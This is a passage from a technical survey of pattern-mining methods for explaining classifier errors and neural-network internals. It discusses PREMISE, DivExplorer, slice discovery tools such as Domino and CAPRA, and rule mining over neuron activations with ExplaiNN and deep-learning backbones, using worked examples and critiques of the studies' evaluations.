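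PREMISE cannot try every possible set of patterns, so it builds one step by step. In each round, it considers adding a word or a pair of words, extending a pattern by a word, or merging two patterns. It makes the change that saves the most bits, if a statistical test gives a *p*-value below 0.01, and stops when no change helps. Because it tries pairs directly, it can find two words that are informative only together, which CIE cannot do. It could still miss three words that are informative together if no pair of them is informative.

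Hedderich and colleagues first tested PREMISE on artificial tables in which they had planted patterns of two to five items. The standard table had 10,000 rows and 1,000 items, and about 90% of each pattern's occurrences were in one class. They scored each method with a version of F1 that gives partial credit for fragments of a pattern. F1 penalises both missed and false patterns, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery. PREMISE scored close to 1 as they varied the number of items, the noise and the balance between classes. Of two subgroup discovery tools, one mostly scored below 0.4 and the other mostly below 0.6.

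### What the error patterns revealed, and whether they helped

Hedderich and colleagues then analysed two models that answer questions about images. Visual7W chose the right answer out of four 54% of the time, and the newer LXMERT scored 70% on its own task. For Visual7W, PREMISE found 29 patterns of errors and 26 of correct answers, while a decision tree produced 4,309 patterns. The error patterns included questions about counting ("how many"), colour, position ("left", "to") and reading signs ("what does … say").

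LXMERT also had trouble counting, but PREMISE found no patterns about colour or position in its errors. Hedderich and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer model handles those questions better. The models answered different sets of questions, though, so the difference may come partly from the data.

The patterns of correct answers were also informative. Visual7W nearly always correctly answered questions about who took the photo, because the answer is nearly always "photographer". It also got credit for questions about the time on a clock without reading the clock, because its vocabulary was so small that the accepted answer was usually a marker for "unknown word".

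The third model labels names of people, places and organisations in text. It had an F1 score of 0.93 on the news dataset it was trained for, but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, which covers more topics. PREMISE took hours to summarise the errors in 190 patterns, while Anchor, run on each error separately, took days and gave about 4,100. Some patterns reflected differences in labelling, such as how to treat "Wall Street" or a possessive "'s". The words "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" in other patterns came from Bible passages that nobody had labelled, so any name the model found there counted as an error.

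This was the only one of the three models that Hedderich and colleagues tried to improve. They took the 50 patterns that saved the most bits, drew five training sentences containing each pattern, and trained the model further on those sentences. Over 20 repetitions, the average F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for sentences drawn at random. The patterns helped, but part of the gain may come from learning OntoNotes's labelling conventions. A stricter comparison would use sentences that the model got wrong, chosen without patterns.

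### Divergence: how much worse is a subgroup?

A bank or a court may care less about a compact summary of errors than about whether any group of people gets much worse treatment. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, proposed measuring this directly. The divergence of an itemset *I* is the error rate in the rows that contain it minus the rate in the whole dataset *D*:

$$\Delta(I) = \text{rate}(I) - \text{rate}(D).$$

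The rate can be the share of all predictions that are wrong, or a narrower measure such as the false positive rate, which is the share of rows with a negative true label that the model labelled positive.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 loan applicants and a classifier that is wrong about 100 of them.

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
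| Under 30 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Self-employed | 250 | 35 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Under 30 and self-employed | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Divergence ranks the pair first. WRAcc, which multiplies divergence by support, would rank "under 30" first, with a score of 0.020 against 0.015 for the pair. Like lift, divergence doesn't account for group size, so the analyst sets a minimum support to exclude groups whose rates are mostly noise. The pair stays in the table with a minimum of 0.05 but not with 0.10.

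The method's software, DivExplorer, computes the divergence of every itemset above the threshold. It adapts frequent-itemset algorithms to count errors along with support, which adds little running time. Pastor reports that DivExplorer took under 20 seconds on five of six datasets, even with a minimum support of 0.01.

The search is exhaustive because divergence, like lift, can rise when an item is added. Pastor demonstrated this with artificial data in which errors clustered in rows where three 0/1 features, *a*, *b* and *c*, were all equal. No single value stood out, as in the exclusive-or problem. DivExplorer ranked the two true groups, all 0s and all 1s, first. Slice Finder, an earlier tool that stops extending a group once its performance is bad enough, returned six pairs such as {*a* = 0, *b* = 0}. It found the full groups only after Pastor raised its threshold.

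### Dividing the divergence among the items

Once a group stands out, the analyst may ask which of its items matter most. DivExplorer answers with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. It adds the items in every possible order and averages the change in divergence that each item brings:

$$\Delta(\alpha \mid I) = \sum_{J \subseteq I \setminus \{\alpha\}} \frac{|J|!\,(|I|-|J|-1)!}{|I|!}\Big[\Delta(J \cup \{\alpha\}) - \Delta(J)\Big].$$

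For the loan applicants, the two conditions can be added in either order. "Under 30" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26 if it comes second, an average of 0.18. "Self-employed" adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 if it comes second, an average of 0.12. The two shares sum to 0.30, the divergence of the pair.

These shares do not show what causes the errors. Among applicants aged 30 or over, the error rate is 7.5% for both the self-employed and everyone else. Self-employment's share of 0.12 comes entirely from the 50 self-employed applicants under 30.

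In the Compas data, a false positive is a defendant with a high risk score who did not reoffend. The overall false-positive rate was 0.088. With a minimum support of 0.1, Pastor found the highest rate, 0.308, among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. The number of prior offences contributed most to the divergence from the overall rate, followed by race, while sex contributed little.

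The support threshold strongly affects which group ranks first. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021), a short companion paper to *Looking for Trouble*, lowers it to 0.0175, or about 100 people. The top group is then men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false positive rate is 0.68.

Some items reduce divergence when added to a pattern. African-American men had a false positive rate 0.062 above the average, but for those with no prior offences the difference was only 0.009. Pastor calls such items corrective, and an analyst who saw only the worst groups would miss them.

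Exhaustive search also reintroduces pattern explosion. On the Adult census data, DivExplorer returned 4,534 itemsets at a minimum support of 0.05. Pastor removed every itemset containing an item that changed the divergence by 0.05 or less, which left 40.

To test whether people could use DivExplorer's output, Pastor planted a bias against defendants over 45 with minor charges, then asked 35 computer science students to pick the groups most affected by errors. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the planted group or one of its two items, compared with 38% of those who saw LIME explanations and 20% of those who saw only example cases. Each condition had only about nine students.

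### Steering the search and comparing models

Listing every frequent itemset becomes impractical with hundreds or thousands of features. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) instead uses an approximate search that a data scientist can steer from a programming notebook. The user can rank subgroups by several measures, such as error rate and coverage, and change the weight of each measure during the analysis. The user can also limit the search to part of the data, or edit a rule to see how each condition affects the error rate. A map shows which subgroups overlap, to help the user avoid picking several versions of the same one.

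Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 experienced data scientists use Divisi while thinking aloud. The participants particularly valued finding variables they had not expected to matter, and they often edited rules. This shows that the tool suits how they work, but not how many important subgroups the approximation misses.

Another way to narrow the search is to ask where two models differ. A group that is hard for both may tell a developer little about which one to use. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, look for a rule that selects similar cases from two populations whose outcomes differ strongly. The populations can be two groups of people, or the results of two models. Their algorithm, DiffSub, maximises

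$$G(s) \cdot E(s) - \lambda\, C(s),$$

where *G* rewards a subgroup *s* that covers a good share of both populations, and *E* measures how much their outcomes differ inside it. *C* measures how far the outcome still depends on other features within the subgroup, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. DiffSub learns the limits of each numeric range during the search, so the analyst doesn't have to cut the features into ranges beforehand.

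Xu and Vreeken compared logistic regression, a linear model, with boosted decision trees on the Adult data. DiffSub selected people without a doctorate whose capital gains were between about 2,600 and 95,700 dollars. Logistic regression misclassified about 20% of them, and the trees about 3%. Two-thirds of this group had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole dataset. DiffSub finds only one subgroup per run, so an analyst who wants more has to remove the first group and search again.

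### Finding groups that have no name

All these methods need columns with meaningful names. A collection of X-rays may come with the patients' age and sex, but no column for whatever confuses the classifier. Slice discovery methods look for groups of errors in a latent space instead. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced a well-known one, Domino, in 2022. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a simplified version to medical images.

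1. Pass each image through CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and compress the resulting vector to get *z*.
2. Record the classifier's predicted probabilities, *ŷ*, for the same image. The original Domino also uses the true label.
3. Sort the images into a fixed number of clusters, so that images in the same cluster have similar vectors and similar predictions.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy in each cluster.

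Step 3 fits a mixture model that gives each image *x* and cluster *S* the score

$$P(S)\; P(z(x) \mid S)\; P(\hat y(x) \mid S)^{\gamma}.$$

A larger γ gives more weight to the predictions and less to what the image looks like. Bissoto and colleagues took the latent space from CLIP rather than from the classifier under study because an outside model may represent things that the classifier's task doesn't require, such as marks on the film.

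Researchers first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and linked both to the diagnosis. A conventional comparison used only one of the marks and missed the much larger accuracy gap caused by the other. Clustering revealed that gap without using labels for either mark. On real X-rays, the researchers found clusters with accuracy below 60%, while most clusters were around 90%. Splitting the images by 20 recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low.

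A skin-lesion classifier was only 5% accurate on one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign ones malignant. The clustering method may explain part of this low accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues gave the classifier's predictions a large weight (γ = 50) when forming clusters. Since malignant lesions are rare in the dataset, a cluster of images that the classifier calls malignant would consist mostly of false alarms. Splitting by age or sex doesn't use the predictions, so it can't isolate false alarms in this way.

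The clusters also came without a description. The X-ray clusters didn't match age, sex or ethnicity. The skin-image clusters did match lesion colour and size, but splitting the images by these features alone didn't reveal the gaps. A doctor who learns that accuracy is below 60% in cluster 7 can't tell whether a new patient belongs to it.

### Supplying a description

One solution is to match clusters with text. *CASPER* (2026) reviews such methods, including Domino and LADDER. Domino uses CLIP, which places images and captions in the same latent space, to compare a cluster with a list of candidate phrases and return the closest. LADDER subtracts the average vector of a class's misclassified images from that of its correctly classified ones. It then retrieves sentences whose vectors point in the direction of the difference, and a language model turns them into hypotheses about which attribute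 the misclassified images lack.

The main object in an image tends to dominate its vector, which hides the background. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) therefore subtracts the class's average vector from each image's vector before clustering. A model is then given several images from one cluster and describes what they share. In one case, it listed furniture, lying down and indoors.

*UNBOX* (2026) generates images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, so it needs no dataset. Another model then gives five descriptors for each image, and *UNBOX* ranks the descriptors by frequency. As with frequent itemsets, a descriptor that is common in every class would also rank high.

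A mined pattern such as {how, many} defines its group exactly, but a caption such as "indoors" only summarises its group and may also apply to thousands of images that the classifier gets right. An analyst could check this by labelling all the images as indoors or outdoors and computing the lift of "indoors" for errors.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also object that a description from a separate language model is not connected to how the classifier reached its answer and may carry the language model's own biases. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts whose values most affect the label in misclassified cases and clusters those cases by the model's scores for these concepts. It then describes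 each cluster by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move its members out of the cluster.

Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods. But it applies only to models with this design and can name only concepts on the model's list. It also focuses on mistaken concepts, although the second stage can go wrong even when every concept is correct.

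The opposite approach is to choose descriptions first and then look for errors. Konforti and colleagues note that some methods generate a list of concepts for an image dataset and measure performance on combinations of them, so the data is again a table of named items. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to models that locate objects in images. It proposes describable patterns and tests statistically whether they affect performance.

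*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical images whose records are missing. Its system, CAPRA, estimates named attributes such as age group and image quality from the image itself. It uses a small set of images with known attributes to correct the estimated probabilities, then compares the classifier's performance across the values of each attribute. The largest performance gap was 18.2 percentage points between age groups on photographs of the retina, and 50.3 points between parts of the body on skin images.

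CAPRA's groups matched the recorded age groups for 83.3% of the retina images, compared with 37.4% for ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. On chest X-rays, ExMap was better at matching the direction in which the X-ray was taken, with 84.2% compared with CAPRA's 70.5%. Li and colleagues still prefer CAPRA there, partly because the performance gap between its groups was 22.5 points, compared with 63.1 for ExMap. Bissoto and colleagues, however, count a large gap as a success. The two teams can judge a large gap differently because real data have no list of the true groups to check against.

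CAPRA's attributes are estimates, and someone has to choose them in advance. If they didn't include hospital tags, CAPRA could not identify a tag as the source of the errors. Domino could group the tagged images together, but a person would still have to notice the tag.

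## Which groups of neurons act together?

Patterns over input features relate a classifier's inputs to its labels but don't describe the steps in between. An analyst can study those steps by looking for groups of units that are active together and for links between groups in different layers.

### Reading rules from the weights

One approach uses the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and needs no activations. *Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) applies it to deep belief networks, an older type of network that learns one layer at a time, with each layer modelling the one below. The algorithm produces one rule for each hidden unit *h*.

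1. Put every unit of the layer below into the rule, as "on" if its weight to *h* is positive and "off" if it is negative.
2. Average the sizes of these weights, ignoring their signs, to get a value *c*.
3. Remove every unit whose weight is no larger than half of *c*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *c* stops changing.

Suppose *h* has weights of 2.0, −1.8, 0.3 and 1.9 from four units. The average size is 1.5, so the unit with weight 0.3 drops out. The new average is 1.9, nothing else drops out, and the rule is

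$$1.9 : h \leftrightarrow x_1 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge x_4.$$

The rule associates *h* with *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> being on and *x*<sub>2</sub> being off. Tran and d'Avila Garcez call 1.9 the rule's confidence value, but it is an average weight, not a share of rows.

This method can handle the exclusive-or problem because it uses all of a unit's weights at once, so it works even when no single input is informative on its own. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained a network with ten hidden units on the exclusive-or table. Nine of the ten rules matched a row of the table, and the one that didn't had by far the lowest confidence value, 0.158.

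Tran and d'Avila Garcez's earlier algorithm mines no rows of data and gives a fixed number of rules. Fischer and colleagues incorrectly describe it as mining all sufficiently strong association rules, which leads to pattern explosion. Even a fixed number of rules can be too many to read. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tran and d'Avila Garcez used networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units, and ten outputs. That gives 1,500 rules for the hidden units, plus 10,000 more that each link one unit in the top hidden layer to one digit.

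The rules were also less accurate than the networks on MNIST, with an average loss of 15.3% over 155 networks. Tran and d'Avila Garcez suggest that the loss builds up as inference passes from layer to layer. The loss fell to 9.3% when they used the rules' accuracy to decide when to slow down and stop training, but that changes the network to make it easier to explain.

A more basic limitation of using weights to find groups is that they show how strongly two neurons would affect a third if both were active, but not whether any real input activates both.

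### ExplaiNN: rules between two layers

Fischer and colleagues mine rules from neuron activations. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, takes two layers at a time and puts their activation matrices side by side. A rule *X* → *Y* means that when the units in *X*, from one layer, are active, the units in *Y*, from the other layer, are usually active too. The choice of threshold above which a unit counts as active can affect which rules the algorithm finds.

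ExplaiNN starts with rules that have labels on the left and units of the last hidden layer on the right, the reverse of the order in which the network computes them. The rule {husky} → {*u*, *v*} therefore means that *u* and *v* are usually both active on images labelled "husky". It doesn't mean that images that activate both units usually have that label. Suppose there are 50 husky images, and *u* and *v* are both active on 45 of them and on 405 other images. The rule has a confidence of 0.9, but the reverse rule, from the units to the label, has a confidence of only 0.1.

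*Prophecy* (2025), a more recent tool, trains decision trees on the on/off states of units to learn rules that predict labels. It can then pass a rule to a verification program that tries to prove it. A proof would show that the rule holds for every input within the stated limits, not only for those in the dataset it was mined from.

### Scoring a set of rules in bits

To avoid pattern explosion, some miners rank patterns by how surprising they are. ExplaiNN instead follows the MDL principle and looks for the set of rules that describes the whole activation table in the fewest bits. PREMISE also follows the MDL principle, as does ExplaiNN's predecessor, introduced in *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them* (2019).

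Without any rules, it has to state separately for each unit which of the *n* rows it is active in. With a rule *X* → *Y*, it can state which of the rows with *X* also have *Y*, and then leave those entries out when it comes to the units in *Y*. For a set of rules *M*, the data cost

$$L(D \mid M) = \sum_{X \to Y \in M} \log_2 \binom{|T_X|}{|T_{Y|X}|} + \sum_{I} \log_2 \binom{n}{|T'_I|} \text{ bits.}$$

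Here *T*<sub>*X*</sub> is the set of rows where *X* is active, and *T*<sub>*Y*|*X*</sub> is the subset of those where *Y* is also active. *T*′<sub>*I*</sub> is the set of rows where unit *I* is active and no rule yet accounts for its activation. ExplaiNN adds the bits needed to state the rules and the necessary counts, so a longer list of rules scores better only if it saves more bits in describing the data than it adds.

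*Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, the supplement to the ExplaiNN paper, works through an example with 100 rows and four units. *A* is active in 40 rows, *B* in 35, *C* in 33 and *D* in 35. *B* and *C* are both active in 30 of the 40 rows with *A*, which suggests the rule {*A*} → {*B*, *C*}. With this rule added, only 5 active entries for *B* and 3 for *C* remain to be stated.

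| What has to be stated | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with *A* | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| Rows with *B* (remaining) | 89.82 | 26.17 |
| Rows with *C* (remaining) | 87.93 | 17.30 |
| Rows with *D* | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| Which rows with *A* have *B* and *C* | – | 29.66 |
| Number of active rows for each unit | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.14 |
| Total | 375.92 | 284.44 |

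The rule saves about 91 bits, so ExplaiNN would keep it. (The example omits about 1.5 bits for stating how many rules there are.)

A rule between unrelated units makes the description longer. If *D* were active in 14 of the 40 rows with *A*, as we'd expect by chance, describing *D* with the rule {*A*} → {*D*} would take 105.2 bits instead of 89.8, not counting the bits for the rule itself. A rule that predicts a unit active on every input would have perfect confidence, but it can't shorten the description because recording where that unit is active already takes 0 bits.

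The same scoring can reject a perfect rule about a rare event. Suppose the table had two more units, both active in the same two rows and nowhere else. A rule from one to the other would save 12.3 bits but take about 16.8 bits to state. Rejecting such rules protects the analyst from coincidences, but it can also hide a small group of inputs that the network processes differently.

### Conditions between AND and OR

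An ordinary itemset counts as present only when every unit in it is active, so large itemsets are easily missed. Suppose five units represent a concept, and each is independently active with probability 0.9 when the concept appears in an image. All five are active in only 59% of those images, but at least four are active in 92%.

ExplaiNN lets a rule apply when at least *k* of the *n* units in its left side, *X*, are active. This is an AND if *k* = *n* and an OR if *k* = 1. ExplaiNN needs the OR for labels because each image has only one label. For example, a rule with {husky, malamute} on the left applies to images with either label.

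The choice of *k* can greatly affect where a rule applies. In the ten-row table used earlier to introduce itemsets, the units *a*, *b* and *c* are all active in only two rows. At least two of them are active in seven rows, including all five with a positive prediction. At least one is active in every row, so an OR of the three would not distinguish between inputs.

ExplaiNN relaxes the right side of a rule in the same way. It must then also list the exceptions, such as a unit in *Y* that stayed off, because a reader must be able to rebuild the table exactly from the description. Each exception adds bits to the description, so the score determines which *k* is best.

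*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) gives some support for counting active units rather than requiring particular ones to be active. It studied spiking networks, whose neurons send on/off pulses. The number of neurons in a group that fired together predicted the activity of a neuron in the next layer about as well as a model that also used which ones had fired. Image classifiers with ReLU units may behave differently, since the sizes of their activations and weights matter too.

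### Growing, merging and chaining rules

Like PREMISE, ExplaiNN can't try every possible set of rules, so it builds one greedily.

1. For each unit *y* that could go on the right, list the left-side units *x* for which {*x*} → {*y*} has a confidence above a threshold, from highest to lowest.
2. Try the top unit on the list as the left side, then the top two, the top three and so on, each with every possible *k*. Add the version that saves the most bits, if any does.
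3. Compare pairs of rules whose left sides are nearly the same. Try merging them into one rule with all the right-side units of both. The new left side is either the units they share or all the units in either.
4. Make the merges that save bits, and repeat step 3 until no merge helps.

Every rule starts with only one unit on the right, so the merging step produces the groups of units. For instance, {husky, malamute} → {*u*} and {husky, malamute} → {*v*} could become {husky, malamute} → {*u*, *v*}.

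The search can miss some rules. In step 2, the third unit on a list can't enter a rule without the two above it, although merging may later correct this. Like CIE, step 1 can also discard units that are uninformative on their own. Lowering the threshold to zero avoids this, but a single "at least *k*" condition still can't express exclusive-or. If *y* is active when exactly one of two units is active, *k* = 1 wrongly includes the inputs that activate both, and *k* = 2 includes only those inputs.

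Fischer and colleagues chain rules to follow a class through several layers. They first mine rules from the labels to groups of units in the last hidden layer. They then use these groups as the left sides of new rules, whose right sides are groups of units in the preceding layer, and repeat this step until they reach a convolutional layer. The result is a trace *X* → *Y* → *Z*.

A trace can fail as a whole even if each of its links holds. Suppose a group *Y* is active on 60 of 100 totem pole images and on 240 other images, and that *Z* is active on 180 of these 300. The link from totem poles to *Y* and the link from *Y* to *Z* both have a confidence of 0.6. But all 180 images could be among the 240 that don't show a totem pole, in which case *Y* and *Z* are never active together on a totem pole image. An analyst can check this by counting the totem pole images that activate both groups.

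Several later methods also connect units across layers. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) uses a standard rule learner to predict each unit's state from the activation values in the previous layer, without reducing those values to on or off. *NeurFlow* (2025) finds relationships between groups of only the most important neurons and uses language models to label the groups.

### Does ExplaiNN find rules that are really there?

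The true rules of a trained network are unknown, so Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables of 10,000 rows. They planted between 10 and 500 rules, each with up to five items on each side and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In tables where the left-side items never occurred together, as with labels, ExplaiNN recovered most of the rules exactly and returned no redundant ones.

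They then planted 100 rules whose left-side items did occur together, and flipped up to 10% of all entries at random. Since each rule occurred in only 2–8% of rows, flipping 10% of the entries adds more false 1s than there are true 1s. ExplaiNN still performed well when there was almost as much noise as signal. But the planted rules had exactly the form that ExplaiNN looks for, and the noise was independent in every cell. The results therefore show that the search works, but they don't show whether real networks are organised this way.

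### What the rules revealed about image classifiers

The simplest real network was a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and 99% accuracy on MNIST. A unit was one filter at one position in the image, rather than a whole channel, so each rule showed both where a filter was active and for which digits. One rule for a filter in the first layer covered the stroke at the top left of both 4 and 9. A filter in the second layer detected horizontal edges, and one group of its positions covered the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Another filter responded to the area around a digit rather than the digit itself.

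Averaging a filter's activations for each digit mostly showed the digit itself, not which parts several digits shared. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) later obtained a similar result with a statistical test for each unit. In one MNIST filter, the significantly active units formed a central vertical stroke, which is characteristic of 1 and 7.

Fischer and colleagues then studied VGG-S, a network trained on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. To see what a group of units responded to, they generated a prototype, an artificial image that strongly activates the whole group. One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five units in the last hidden layer. The prototype for all five units resembled the flat faces of these breeds, while prototypes for the individual units were hard to interpret.

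Other rules separated huskies from malamutes, a similar breed. One group of units was active for both, and its prototype showed their shared features. Prototypes for units linked only to huskies showed a sharper head with more pointed ears, while those for units linked only to malamutes showed fluffier fur. Rules can also divide a class. The prototype for all Great Danes was unreadable, but ExplaiNN found three groups of units for them, each matching a different colour and pattern of coat.

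Some groups were less expected, such as two units linked to both jackfruit and squirrel monkeys. The top of the monkey's head may resemble the fruit in shape and texture, but this is only a guess based on the prototype. Fischer and colleagues also observed that prototypes for larger groups tended to be sharper. To test how much of this clarity comes from ExplaiNN's choice of group, these prototypes could be compared with prototypes for the same number of units, each chosen because it is active on the class.

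In the trace for totem poles, the prototypes in the last two hidden layers resembled the carved animals. In the last convolutional layer, separate groups responded to parts of the object, such as a vertical structure in the centre of the image or a roof-like shape at the top.

A trace for nine other dog breeds showed animals from the side, with groups of filters for legs at the bottom of the image and for dogs' faces and clouds at the top. Fischer and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, because side views are common in the training photographs. The trace links the units to side views, but showing that the network relies on side views would require a test on dogs photographed from the front.

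These examples are a selection. ExplaiNN returned from a few hundred up to 3,000 rules, depending on the network and layer, which is still a lot for a person to read. It took minutes to run on MNIST and up to six hours on ImageNet.

### What changes when a network learns flowers?

Fischer and colleagues also used ExplaiNN to study fine-tuning, in which a trained network receives further training on a new task. They mined rules from flower labels to the last hidden layer of a version of VGG-S fine-tuned on about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. As expected, the prototypes emphasised the colour and shape of the flowers.

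Fischer and colleagues then generated prototypes for the same units in the original network, which had never been required to classify these flowers. These prototypes had almost the same shapes and patterns as those from the fine-tuned network, but less intense colours. Both networks' prototypes also included animal-like features such as eyes and beaks. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly rerouted existing information rather than created new features.

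Fischer (2022) is more cautious in *More than the sum of its parts*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, and says only that the similarity might indicate this. The caution seems right because fine-tuning often leaves the earlier layers fixed, in which case their units would look the same whatever the new task was. Similar prototypes also don't show that the units respond the same way to real photographs of flowers. Comparing both networks' activations on the same images would test this more directly.

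### Removing the connections that the rules name

The findings so far are associations, so Fischer and colleagues changed VGG-S to test whether the network uses the units in its rules. For each class, they zeroed the weights to that class from all the units in the last hidden layer that a rule linked to it. They then measured how often the network still classified images of that class correctly. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights leading to that class.

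For every class, accuracy fell much further with the rule-based choice, in most cases to 0. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as spotted salamander for fire salamander, dumbbell for barbell or monastery for palace.

This is real evidence that the rules find connections that matter. If the named units had merely been active at the same time as others that did the work, removing their weights would have had little effect. But random weights are an easy comparison to beat, because of how the last layer computes the score of a class *c*:

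$$\text{score}_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ic}\, a_i.$$

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation of unit *i*, *w*<sub>*ic*</sub> is its weight to the class, and *b*<sub>*c*</sub> is a constant. A unit with zero activation adds nothing, so removing its weight has no effect. ExplaiNN picks units that are usually active on the class, while a random choice may include many inactive ones.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and 100 of them are active on an image. Each active unit adds 0.2 to the correct class's score, which totals 20, while the runner-up scores 17. Zeroing 20 random weights removes about two active units and lowers the score to 19.6, so the prediction stays the same. Zeroing the weights from 20 active units lowers it to 16, and the runner-up wins. If every image of the class is like this one, accuracy on the class falls to 0, although 80% of its score remains. A stricter comparison would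 zero the weights of the same number of units, chosen individually for their largest average contribution to the class rather than by rules.

Because the formula adds the units' contributions together, the test can't establish whether the units work as a group. Removing five weights lowers the score by exactly the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone. Any special effect of the combination would have to arise in other layers, so testing the traces would require interventions on the earlier layers too.

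A simple explanation for the replacement labels is that Fischer and colleagues removed only the weights to one class, so units shared by the fire salamander and the spotted salamander still added to the spotted salamander's score. For the same reason, the test doesn't show that the removed units held the only information about a class. Retraining the last layer without those units would show how well the remaining ones could replace them.

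### Backbones: units that cover a group of inputs

ExplaiNN keeps a group of units if the group helps compress the table. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) instead finds, for each neuron, the activation threshold that best separates a class from the others, and keeps the neurons that separate it most cleanly. This is quick and directly targets differences between classes, but it scores each neuron separately and so can miss neurons that are informative only in combination.

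In *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) look for units that cover as many inputs in a chosen group as possible, and call the resulting set a backbone. The group can be, for instance, all correctly classified dogs or all dogs that the network mistook for cats.

They also define an active unit differently. For each input, they multiply the size of each unit's activation by the sum of the sizes of its weights, and give a 1 to the *r* units with the highest results. A unit with a small activation can therefore count as active if its weights are large.

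Taking every unit that is active for some input in the group could return nearly the whole network, while taking only those active for all of them could return nothing. Livanos and Davidson therefore state the task as an optimisation problem, related to the classic problem of covering a collection with as few sets as possible. If *N*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*i*</sup> is the set of units active on input *j* of group *i*, and *R*<sup>*i*</sup> is the backbone of that group, the strict version is

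$$\min \sum_i |R^i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^i \subseteq N^i_j \ \text{ for all } i, j, \qquad R^i \cap R^k = \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \neq k.$$

Every input must activate the whole backbone of its group, and no two backbones may share a unit. Each backbone must also form a connected network with at least one unit from every layer. Without the layer requirement, an empty backbone would be the best answer.

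Livanos and Davidson prove that this problem is computationally intractable. It may also have no solution, so they relax it to allow some uncovered inputs and some shared units. The relaxed version was still slow, so they propose a heuristic based on frequent patterns.

1. Search for sets of units that are active on every input in the group. If none of them forms a connected network through all the layers, lower the minimum support by one input and search again.
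2. Once a connected set appears, make it the start of the backbone.
3. Add the next most frequent pattern, and continue as long as this improves the F-score.

This is an F1 score for how well the backbone predicts which units are active on each input of the group, so it falls when the backbone omits active units or includes rarely active ones.

A simplified version of this search on the earlier ten-row table, with one layer and single units as patterns, shows how it differs from a search for discriminative patterns. For the five positive predictions, the search starts with *a*, which is active on all five and gives an F-score of 0.56. Adding *b* raises the score to 0.78 and adding *c* raises it to 0.86, but adding *d* lowers it to 0.79, so the backbone is {*a*, *b*, *c*}. For the negative predictions, the backbone is {*a*, *b*, *d*}. Both backbones contain *a* and *b* because units that are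 common in a group improve coverage even if they are also common elsewhere.

### How well do backbones work?

Livanos and Davidson tested the heuristic mainly on two networks, one that detected birdsong in audio recordings and one that recognised the faces of 12 people. They counted an input as covered if it activated at least one complete connected part of the backbone, a weaker requirement than activating all of it.

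| | Birdsong: heuristic | Birdsong: relaxed optimisation | Faces: heuristic | Faces: relaxed optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | nearly 100% | 60% | 64.5% | 72% |
| Overlap between backbones | 3% | 30% | 51% | 55% |
| Running time | 12 minutes | 24 hours | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

The heuristic was clearly better on birdsong, where Livanos and Davidson had to relax the optimisation greatly to get an answer within a day. On faces it was faster and had slightly less overlap, but covered fewer inputs. About half the units in those backbones were shared, so the backbones did not distinguish the 12 people very clearly.

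The backbones could also classify inputs by giving each one the label of the most similar backbone. Their median accuracy was 78.5% on birdsong, compared with 85.2% for the network, and 45% on faces, compared with 60%. But the backbones were sometimes right where the network was wrong, so they might help catch its mistakes.

Livanos and Davidson made separate backbones for correct and incorrect predictions. They flagged a prediction if its active units resembled those of a typical mistake but not those of a typical correct prediction of that class. On birdsong, this flagged nearly two-thirds of the mistakes and only 5% of the correct predictions. The task has only two classes, so they switched each flagged prediction to the other class. Median accuracy rose from 85.2% to 91.3%, and accuracy improved in all ten training and test splits.

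On faces, the method flagged 21.4% of the mistakes and 12.1% of the correct predictions. For a network that is right 60% of the time, that is roughly 9 mistakes and 7 correct answers flagged in every 100 predictions. Correcting a flagged mistake also requires choosing the right name from the 11 others, and Livanos and Davidson could correct only about a third of mistakes. Changing the flagged predictions therefore lowered accuracy on average. Livanos and Davidson suspect the small dataset was the cause, but say their results can't separate the effect of having only two classes from that of having a more accurate network.

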